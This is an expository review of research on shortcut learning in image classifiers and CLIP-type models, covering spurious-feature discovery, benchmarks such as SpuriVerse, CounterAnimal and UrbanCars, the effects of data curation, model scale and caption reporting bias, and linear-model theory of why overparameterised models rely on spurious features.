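Before a neural network gives an answer, it turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation. In a source probe, the tester leaves the network unchanged, records these numbers for many examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict where each example came from. Compton and colleagues used this method to find hospital information in their disease models.

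A successful probe shows that the model's representation contains a cue, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, d for signs of disease and h for the hospital, and the model's disease score is 2d + 0h. The probe can identify the hospital perfectly from h, but changing h doesn't change the score. If the score were 2d + h, the probe would give the same result, but the model would be using the hospital.

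To tell these models apart, a tester has to change h while holding d fixed, or compare groups of patients. Compton and colleagues' evidence that the cue was used came from comparing their shortcut and leftover groups. A failed probe doesn't prove that the cue is absent either, because the representation might contain it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### Finding features nobody suspected

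All the tests so far require someone to name a cue or a source first. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead searched for cues in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They started with a classifier trained to resist tiny misleading changes to an image, because such a model's features are easier for people to interpret. For each class, they multiplied each of the model's internal numbers by its weight in that class's score. They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways these contributions vary between training images. Because of the weights, the components reflect what affects the prediction as well as what the model has stored.

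A person looked at ten components per class. For each component, they saw an artificial image that strongly activates it and five training images, with heatmaps of the relevant areas. If these consistently showed something other than the object, they marked the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, the list contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

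Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed examples of shortcut reliance by testing models on real photographs that showed the cue without the object. Several models classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary test sets contain few such photographs, so they rarely reveal these errors.

They then collected 75 photographs of this kind for each of 100 features. A model's score is its average AUC, the probability that it rates a real image of the class above an image that shows only the cue. The image model ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on standard ImageNet alone and 0.910 after pretraining on a larger version with about 21,000 classes. A variant first trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, scored 0.879.

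Separate labels for bird feeders and eucalyptus may explain the better score with 21,000 classes. But Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that misled at least two of four chosen classifiers, which may make the test harder for models similar to those four.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used discovered features to run a group test without labelling every image. They examined the five most important internal features for each ImageNet class, 5,000 class-feature pairs in total, and judged 630 of the pairs, in 357 classes, to be spurious. An image's spuriosity is the average strength of its class's spurious features, after subtracting each feature's mean for the class and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, an image of an otter has high spuriosity if the otter is in water and low spuriosity if it is on land.

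For each class, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on the ten test images with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the cues were weak. The same classes tended to have large gaps in different models (average correlation 0.69), which suggests that the gaps depend more on the training data than on the model's design.

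Wang and colleagues argue that collecting more data wouldn't help, because the spurious cues would remain correlated with the labels. Their experiment doesn't test this, since nearly all the models were trained on the same ImageNet images. The exceptions were CLIP models, which match images with text and were trained on more data. Some of these did better on low-spuriosity images than expected from their accuracy on high-spuriosity images.

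According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the search that produced the 630 features missed the cues for hummingbirds, freight cars and koalas. A single search can miss spurious features even in a dataset as closely studied as ImageNet.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's representation as a combination of at most 64 components from a stock of 30,000. Many of the most active components correspond to something recognisable, such as a colour or an object. The attribution of component j is how much the match score y between an image and a text would fall without it:

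R_j = y − y(with a_j = 0) ≈ a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

Here a_j is the strength of the component in the image, and ∂y/∂a_j is the sensitivity of the score to that strength. In the two-number example, the hospital's attribution would be zero in the model that ignores it, no matter how well a probe could read the hospital.

Dreyer and colleagues flagged components that contributed far more to an image's score than they usually do for that class, then inspected them by hand. They found more than 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous words (a crane can be a bird or a machine), compound nouns, writing in the image, and spurious visual correlations. Some of these failures are problems with language rather than shortcuts.

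In a separate case study, the researchers trained a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, on features from a medical version of CLIP. Attribution showed that red colouring counted as evidence against melanoma. The researchers confirmed that this affected diagnoses by adding red to the images, which lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. Retraining the classifier with random variation in the red component reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy to about 5 percentage points.

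### Starting from observed failures

A model's recorded mistakes can also reveal shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. They asked GPT-4o which errors were due to spurious correlations, and it selected 1,717. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For example, an umbrella in an image can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even though the sun is visible.

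For each remaining case, Yang and colleagues generated ten synthetic images with the misleading feature and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. The SpuriVerse benchmark contains the original image and the ten synthetic images with the feature for each case, for a total of 1,364 questions. The table shows results for some of the 15 models tested.

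| Model | Original images | Synthetic images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 37.9% on the original images, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because the researchers chose only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so its own score was bound to be low, and models that make similar mistakes would also do badly. The best models scored about 50% on the synthetic images, which are a fairer comparison, but this was still far below their accuracy on ordinary questions.

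Some cases may also have passed by chance. Suppose a model had a 50% chance of getting each image right, with or without the feature, and its answers were independent. With ten images per group, it would show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time, and at least one of three such models would do so about 35% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain all the passes, since 64% of the 194 cases passed, but ten images per group are too few to confirm each case separately.

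Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on synthetic images from some of the cases. Its accuracy on original images from other cases rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that models partly depend on shortcuts for their accuracy on ordinary questions. The model may instead have learned a new shortcut of avoiding the most obvious answer, which was usually wrong in this training data.

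### A protocol for growing datasets

To find out whether more data increases reliance on a shortcut, a developer can repeat a group test as the dataset grows. Suppose the developers of the bird model start with 2,000 photographs, then add pictures from popular websites, where more of the birds appear against their usual backgrounds. They could proceed as follows:

1. Collect a separate test set with about 400 photographs for each combination of bird and background, and use it throughout.
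2. Build nested training sets, each containing the previous one, with 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 photographs.
3. Train the same kind of model on each set several times, with equally careful tuning.
4. Plot each group's accuracy against the size of the training set, and calculate the average using the proportions expected in use.
5. Draw 2,000 photographs at random from each training set and repeat the training, so that the composition changes but the size doesn't.

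The results below are invented. The average is for a model used on equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of the birds against their usual background.

| Training photographs | Usual background | Average accuracy | Both usual groups | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on land, size held at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 92.6% | 94% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
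| 8,000 | 90% | 94.3% | 96% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| 32,000 | 95% | 96.0% | 98% | 64% | 52% | 38% |

Average accuracy rises by 3.4 points while accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, falls by 10. A developer who plotted only the average would see the usual curve of diminishing returns. The last column shows that the change in composition caused the fall. With the number of photographs held fixed, accuracy on the worst group falls by 24 points, and the additional photographs recover 14 of them.

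The largest training set has more birds on unusual backgrounds than the smallest (1,600 compared with 400), but they make up 5% of the set instead of 20%. Those 1,600 are enough to build a set of 8,000 photographs with the original 80-to-20 mix. If a model trained on that set classified 70% of waterbirds on land correctly, more data with the same mix would improve accuracy, and the developers should change what they collect. If accuracy fell below 62%, the amount of data would itself be harmful, which would support the claim that larger datasets make shortcuts worse even when their composition stays the same.

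A fall of 10 points is clearly larger than the sampling error with 400 photographs in each test group, but could easily be chance with 50. The developers should also paste the same birds onto both kinds of background and test every model on the resulting images. If the gap in accuracy between the two versions widens as the training set grows, the models are relying more on the background.

### Limits

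The protocol tracks only the features that the developers label. If the new websites also add a watermark to their waterbird pictures, the curves for water and land may not reveal it. Repeating a search for unknown features at each size would help, but people can mark only the cues they recognise. For example, a person looking at a chest X-ray would be unlikely to suspect the tiny central patch from which Compton and colleagues' model could often identify the hospital.

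Human judgement also affects which cues count as spurious. One machine-learning researcher labelled the components in Neuhaus and colleagues' study, and a second person checked them and removed 15 of the first 337. Two members of Yang and colleagues' team reviewed the SpuriVerse cases, starting from possible explanations that GPT-4o had generated for its own errors.

Published tests may end up in training data. A model that has memorised the answers can appear to resist a shortcut it would still follow on new examples. Balepur and colleagues couldn't rule out that their models had seen the missing questions before. Mohammad and Younis keep part of their benchmark hidden for future testing, which reduces this risk only while those questions stay private.

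A difference in accuracy can also have causes other than a shortcut. In 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, models did worse when the spurious cue was strong. For car wheels, accuracy was 54 points lower on the images with the strongest cues, which included the body of the car. Many of these images show both a wheel and a car, so a prediction of "car" is wrong only because the label is "car wheel". In the five classes where strong cues lowered accuracy the most, 80% of the images with strong cues contained several objects, compared with 8% of the images with weak cues.

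Planting a cue in the training data gives clearer evidence about what causes a model's errors. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes training models on data in which an artificial signal always agrees with the right answer, then testing them on data where that link is broken. It reports accuracy and the *shortcut rate*, the share of test answers that match the signal. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on a test where the signal always points to a wrong answer. If 45% of all answers match the signal, it accounts for nearly all the errors, but if only 5% do, most of the errors have another cause. The method works only for planted cues, so it can't measure how many natural shortcuts a model has learned.

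## Whether web-scale image and text data remove shortcuts

CLIP-type models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images by matching each image with its caption. They can then classify a photograph by choosing the caption that fits it best, such as "a photo of a gull", without training on that task.

These models are trained on some of the largest and most varied image collections, so they are a good test of the claim that scale weakens shortcuts. Two studies of public models reached different conclusions. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds, while larger datasets made little difference. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that dataset size predicted accuracy on its hardest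 test, while model size did not.

Most of these models' names include their size and patch width. In "ViT-B/16", B stands for base, the smallest size discussed here (L, H, g and bigG are larger), and 16 is the width in pixels of the square patches into which the model divides each image.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang and colleagues (not the team behind *Spuriosity Rankings*) built a test called CounterAnimal. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photographs by hand, then labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass or water.

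They then ran one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the 400 million images of LAION-400M, and compared its accuracy on each animal across backgrounds. They kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which the model did best, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it did worst. For example, the model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The finished test has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

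The table gives results for some of the other models they tested.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B (curated) | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
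| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (curated) | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

For ViT-B/16, five times as much data from the same kind of source reduced the drop by less than a point. Even this gain may be overstated, because the photographs were selected using a model trained on LAION-400M, and other models trained on that dataset probably share its particular failures.

Larger models and models trained on curated data both had smaller drops in accuracy from the easy photographs to the hard ones. But the drop in points also shrinks when a model becomes more accurate on both groups. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B misclassified 26.8% of the easy photographs and 46.8% of the hard ones, so its error rate was 1.7 times as high on the hard group. For ViT-bigG/14 the error rates were 12.4% and 23.0%, a ratio of 1.9, and the curated ViT-L/14 also had a ratio of 1.9. By this measure, neither size nor curation made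 the models rely less on whatever separates the two groups. However, Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions hold after adjusting for each model's overall accuracy.

Models trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups than CLIP models of similar accuracy. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the CLIP model trained on DFN-2B both scored 85.0% on the easy group, but on the hard group the ImageNet model scored 75.0% and the CLIP model 70.6%. This suggests that web data contain shortcuts of their own. The result also reflects how the photographs were chosen. They were selected because they misled a CLIP model, so they will tend to mislead other CLIP models most. Many earlier tests had the opposite bias, because researchers designed them around the failures of ImageNet models.

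Training a model to match images with captions does not obviously protect against shortcuts. If most images with "polar bear" in the caption show snow, then snow helps the model pick the right caption. Wang and colleagues proved for a simplified linear model that a strong enough correlation of this kind produces large errors on images where the background is misleading. They also fine-tuned CLIP models on images in which each of nine classes usually had its own background colour. Caption matching gave no more protection than training on ordinary labels, even when the captions named the colour.

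### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

CounterAnimal uses natural photographs, so the animal itself may look different from one background to another. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, and one in water is usually standing.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They cut out each animal with a segmentation model, placed it on plain grey and enlarged it to fill the image. The gap between the easy and hard groups should have disappeared if backgrounds were its only cause, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 it fell only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. They conclude that the hard photographs are probably harder for other reasons too.

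Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the gap to backgrounds. Their method divides an image into clusters of similar patches, blocks the model from using each cluster in turn, and measures how much worse the image matches the predicted caption. They count a wrong answer as caused by the background if the clusters that matter most lie mainly outside the animal.

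In their analysis, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. These background errors affected about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they explain 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

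The two estimates, 6.5 points out of 15.0 and 1.4 out of 14.5, probably err in opposite directions. The first may be too high, because enlarging the cut-out animals removes differences in distance as well as background. The second may be too low, because a model can rely mainly on a cat's spots and still use the grass behind it to choose between jaguar and cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues would count a wrong choice there as a confusion between similar animals. By either estimate, backgrounds seem to account for less than half of the gap in these two models.

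Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled test, COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, then varied its size, viewpoint and position. Changing the background alone lowered the ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 24 points. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images may explain part of the drop.

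The share of errors that were background-driven varied little with model size. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it was 16.9% for ViT-L/14, 16.4% for ViT-H/14 and 17.8% for ViT-bigG/14. It roughly doubled for all three when the object was smaller. This fits the error ratios on CounterAnimal, where larger models make fewer mistakes but backgrounds cause about the same proportion of them.

### The study of 194 models

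Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images. They used ImageNet to measure ordinary accuracy, and two tests of worst-group accuracy:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model has to say whether each person is blonde. Hair colour correlates with gender, and the worst group is typically blonde men.
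- UrbanCars contains composite images of a city car or a country car. Each car stands against a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. This gives eight groups, and in the hardest both the background and the object point to the wrong answer.

The table shows how well model size and dataset size predicted the results. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

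| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy also predicted performance on UrbanCars poorly (0.27). Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found for milder changes of data source doesn't extend to this test.

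Larger models often have better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Their 11 sets of such models gave 26 pairs. On average, the larger model in each pair was 2.6 points better on ImageNet but 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars.

The UrbanCars average is misleading because the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 pairs and worse in 13. Nine pairs come from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and in these the larger model was 14.9 points worse on average. In the other 17 pairs, it was 1.5 points better on average. The loss therefore seems specific to particular models, and the study doesn't explain it.

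### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested models of four sizes trained on LAION-2B, so their results can be compared directly.

| Model | CounterAnimal drop (points) | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13.5 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 87.6% | 78.4% |

The largest model did best on all three tests. The results differed most for ViT-H/14, which did well on CounterAnimal and very badly on UrbanCars.

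One likely reason is that UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and an added object, while CounterAnimal varies only the background. Sarridis and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for different kinds of UrbanCars images.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleading | 0.49 | 0.61 |
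| Object misleading | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both misleading | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models performed almost as well with a misleading background as with no misleading cue, which is consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues. Misleading objects accounted for most of the drop in performance. A larger model may recognise the cow more reliably and then give it too much weight.

The tests are also scored differently, since CounterAnimal averages over 45 animals and UrbanCars takes the worst result among eight groups. A model that labels most cars "country" regardless of the setting will do badly on some group of city cars, and so score low on UrbanCars, even if it uses no shortcut. Large differences between similar models, such as the fall from 72.8% to 48.8%, may partly reflect a general tendency to give one answer.

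This preference can depend on the wording of the captions. When Sarridis and colleagues used a different set of 80 caption templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. That is still weak, but statistically significant for 194 independent models. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 87.2% on UrbanCars for a ViT-L/14 trained on OpenAI's data, but models trained on the same data averaged 48.7% in the larger study. Neither paper explains the difference.

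The disagreement about dataset size is smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues compared datasets of 400 million images or more, while the 194 models include some trained on much less. The table shows averages for models trained on some of the datasets.

| Dataset (number of images at the end of the name) | ImageNet | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | 3.8% | 21.2% |
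| CommonPool-128M | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| LAION-400M | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 62.2% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | 74.7% | 60.8% |

Models trained on 13 million images can hardly recognise anything, so their poor results are weak evidence about shortcuts. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B added 1.9 points on UrbanCars, similar to the 0.9-point change on CounterAnimal. Going from one billion to 12.8 billion CommonPool images added 20.7 points on ImageNet and nothing on UrbanCars. These averages mix models of different designs, but they suggest that beyond a few hundred million images, more data of the same kind did little to improve worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

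The 194 models share 24 datasets and 16 families, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence either. With 24 independent cases, a correlation of 0.41 would barely reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

### Curated and unfiltered data

Both studies recommend better data. On CounterAnimal, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B, a dataset selected by a filtering network, dropped 14.4 points, compared with 20.0 for one trained on LAION-2B. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, which builds on DFN, averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone.

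Their other averages don't support such a large effect. DFN-2B averaged 62.8% on UrbanCars and LAION-2B 62.2%. The curated DataComp-1B and its unfiltered counterpart, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0%, although DataComp-1B scored much higher on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset, averaged 49.7% on UrbanCars, lower than CommonCrawl-2.5B's average.

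Besides its filtering, DFNDR-2B differs from the other datasets by adding a step called dataset reinforcement. It was also introduced with the MobileCLIP2 models, the family that did best on UrbanCars. The high average could come from the filtering, the extra step or the design of those models.

DataComp's filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matches its caption, and keeps the images that score well. This removes captions unrelated to their images, which should help a model recognise objects. But a photo of a polar bear on snow captioned "polar bear" passes the filter, so the correlation between bears and snow remains. A filter would have to select images of polar bears on other backgrounds, such as grass, to break that correlation.

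### Mixing sources

A 2022 experiment helps to explain why adding more web data isn't enough. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six separate sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, the photo-sharing site Flickr and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. They tested the models on sketches, artistic versions and unusual views of ImageNet objects. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images helped most with objects in unfamiliar positions and settings.

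They then mixed two sources, Flickr and LAION, hoping to combine their strengths. With 7.5 million images from each, OOD accuracy at a given ImageNet accuracy was between the levels for each source alone. Using all 30 million available images could make a model more accurate overall, but it didn't change the OOD accuracy at a given ImageNet accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simple linear model. Training on each source gives the features different weights, and training on a mixture gives weights in between. Similarly, in the invented bird example, adding the reserve's pictures weakened the link between background and label, but using the reserve's pictures alone would have reduced the shortcut more.

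The same theory supports using an existing model to filter the data, if that model is more robust than one trained on the unfiltered data. Training on the examples it selects makes the new model more robust, but not more robust than the existing one. Any shortcut the existing model relies on may therefore survive the filtering.

These experiments used 5 to 15 million images per source, far fewer than current datasets contain. Nguyen and colleagues expected the pattern to hold at larger scales because models trained on small and large samples of one source usually fall on the same line. They did not test mixtures of billions of images.

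### What captions leave out

Web data can also fail because captions rarely mention some facts. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this *reporting bias* in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Someone who posts a picture of a cat beside a dog will probably write "my cat and dog" without saying which is on the left. People also seldom count what everyone can see or mention what is absent.

To measure this, Kamath and colleagues searched captions for relevant words and checked samples by hand. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B describe a visible spatial relation, 0.1% contain a relevant negation, 0.2% describe what comes before or after the scene, and 1.7% give a count. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

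They then tested five sizes of CLIP model on multiple-choice questions about each skill.

| Skill | Range for the five CLIP models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 26.0–30.6% | 25.0% |
| Negation | 11.5–13.2% | 25.0% |
| Before or after an event | 52.0–59.0% | 50.0% |
| Counting | 43.4–64.1% | 11.1% |

The negation scores are below chance because the models tend to ignore the word "not". Each question has one correct caption, which denies something false of the object, and three wrong ones, which deny something true, such as "a photo of a car that is not red" for a red car. A model that only matches words will pick a wrong caption because it mentions "red". Training hardly discourages this shortcut, because ignoring "not" rarely gives the wrong match.

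Kamath and colleagues tested 32 models trained on 80 million to two billion LAION images. More computing power improved counting, the skill that captions cover best, although the counting images came from LAION, so the models may have seen them. It helped very little with negation and not at all with spatial relations or time. A dataset 25 times as large has 25 times as many negations, but the share of captions in which ignoring them does no harm stays the same. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either.

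This result applies to CLIP models trained on web captions, and other models do better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial relations and 64.7% on negation. OpenAI keeps the model's training data secret, so nobody outside the company can tell whether scale, better captions or a different training method explains these scores. Size sometimes helped too. LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, scored 37.6% on spatial relations with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion.

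People more often mention facts that captions usually omit when they are asked to. Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a standard captioned dataset, 2% of captions contained a negation and 2% described an earlier or later event. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Instructions that asked only for counts and positions produced few negations and almost no mentions of time, so dataset designers have to know in advance what is missing.

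There is less evidence that such captions improve a model. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and it scored 54.4% on the counting test. It scored 50.7% when fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting. The test has only 507 questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

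## Whether larger models rely on shortcuts more or less

The tests of CLIP models didn't settle whether larger models rely more on shortcuts, and either result is plausible. A larger model can learn complicated core features that a small one cannot represent. It can also memorise the training examples that contradict a shortcut, which lets it fit them without learning a better rule.

### Memorising the exceptions

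Suppose a model is large enough to fit all 2,000 bird photographs in the invented collection. A rule based on the background gets 1,900 right and leaves 100 to memorise, while a rule based on the bird is right 93% of the time and leaves 140. If training favours the solution that needs the least memorising, the model will use the background and memorise the 100 exceptions. It then scores 100% on the training photographs, but memorising the exceptions doesn't help it recognise a new gull on land.

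Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed this explanation in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, a follow-up to the original Waterbirds study. They varied the width of a neural network that identified blonde people in CelebA. For Waterbirds, they fed the output of a fixed, pretrained network into simple classifiers with 1 to 10,000 random features. They trained all these models with *reweighting*, which makes each group count equally towards the loss, however few images it has.

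| Dataset | Model | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Networks that fit every training image | 100% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | Classifier with 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Classifiers that fit every training image | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy rose with size on both datasets.

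Increasing model size was harmful only when training used reweighting. Reweighting improved worst-group accuracy in small models, but larger models lost that benefit. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, because even a small model lowers its average loss by following the majority.

Reweighting fails in large models because it only multiplies each example's loss by a number, which has little effect once a model can bring every loss close to zero.

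Removing images from the larger groups works better than reweighting. If the developers of the bird model keep 50 photographs from each of the four groups, a model that uses the background rule has to memorise 100 of the 200, and one that uses the bird rule has to memorise 14. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups in CelebA this way, keeping 3.4% of the images. A large network then reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the narrowest network trained on all the images with reweighting. With balanced groups, larger models did better than smaller ones on both measures.

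Adding photographs with the original mix would not have the same effect, because the shortcut would still need less memorising.

### The cost of a shortcut in a linear model

To make the argument exact, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier. The label is +1 or −1, and so is a spurious attribute that equals the label in most examples. The classifier receives three kinds of input:

- The core feature is the label plus random noise.
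- The spurious feature is the spurious attribute plus much less noise.
- A further N features are pure noise, with a combined squared length of about s² in each example.

N stands for the model's size. When N is large, the noise features of any two examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by adding weight in the direction of that example's noise features, which corrects its score and has almost no effect on the others.

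Many sets of weights will then fit all the examples. Training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights while still giving every example a score of at least 1 in the right direction.

Suppose the classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of 1, and that feature's noise is small enough to ignore. Examples that follow the spurious correlation then score 1. An exception scores −1, so its fingerprint must contribute 2 to bring the score to 1. This adds 4/s² to the sum of squared weights, so with m exceptions the sum is 1 + 4m/s².

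If the classifier uses the core feature instead, the noise in that feature leaves a fixed share of all n examples below the required score, so the total is at least c·n/s², where c is a constant. The total grows with m for the shortcut and with n for the core feature, so the shortcut gives the smaller total when exceptions are rare enough.

In their theorem, the large classifier has an error rate of at least two thirds on the worst group, which is worse than guessing. With unlimited data, reweighting and no noise features, the error rate is below one quarter. But the proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, compared with about one in 20 in Waterbirds.

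Simulations with a related non-linear classifier showed the same harm when one example in ten was an exception. Worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 45% for large ones. Larger size no longer reduced this accuracy when the groups were the same size, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough relative to the core feature.

### Ordinary training and hidden penalties

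Reweighting requires labels for the spurious feature, which developers often don't have. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied ordinary training instead. They measure reliance on a shortcut as

C = Cov(f(x̃_c, x_s), y)

To calculate C, a tester keeps the spurious part x_s of each input, replaces the core part with x̃_c from an unrelated input, and measures how much the model's output f still varies with the original label y. In a photograph of a boat, for example, the tester would keep the blue background and replace the boat with a truck. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

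In linear regression, C depends on *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights that helps stop a model from fitting noise. For example, suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1, that have a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli's formula then becomes C = 0.81τ/((1 + τ)² − 0.81), where τ is the effective strength of the penalty.

| Penalty τ | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | C |
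|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Because the penalty applies to squared weights, it is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight, so some of the weight moves to the spurious feature. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights so much that the output hardly depends on the input.

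Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest test loss on familiar data. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions on the data, this penalty falls in the range where C is positive and still rising. Some reliance on the shortcut therefore helps the model predict familiar data.

To study size, they used a network with a large hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which training changes only the output weights. When the number of parameters p is far larger than the number of examples n, this network behaves like linear regression with the penalty

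λ̃ = r·D/n + λ·D/(b·p)

Here D is the number of input values, λ is the penalty the developer chose, and r and b depend on the hidden layer's non-linear function. Even if the developer sets λ to zero, the first term remains, so a large network behaves as if it had a penalty on its weights and uses the shortcut.

The formula doesn't imply that reliance keeps growing with size. Its first term does not contain p, so adding parameters to a network already much larger than its dataset leaves that term unchanged. More data of the same kind shrinks the term. As long as the penalty is in the range where C rises with it, this lowers C and so reduces reliance on the shortcut in this model.

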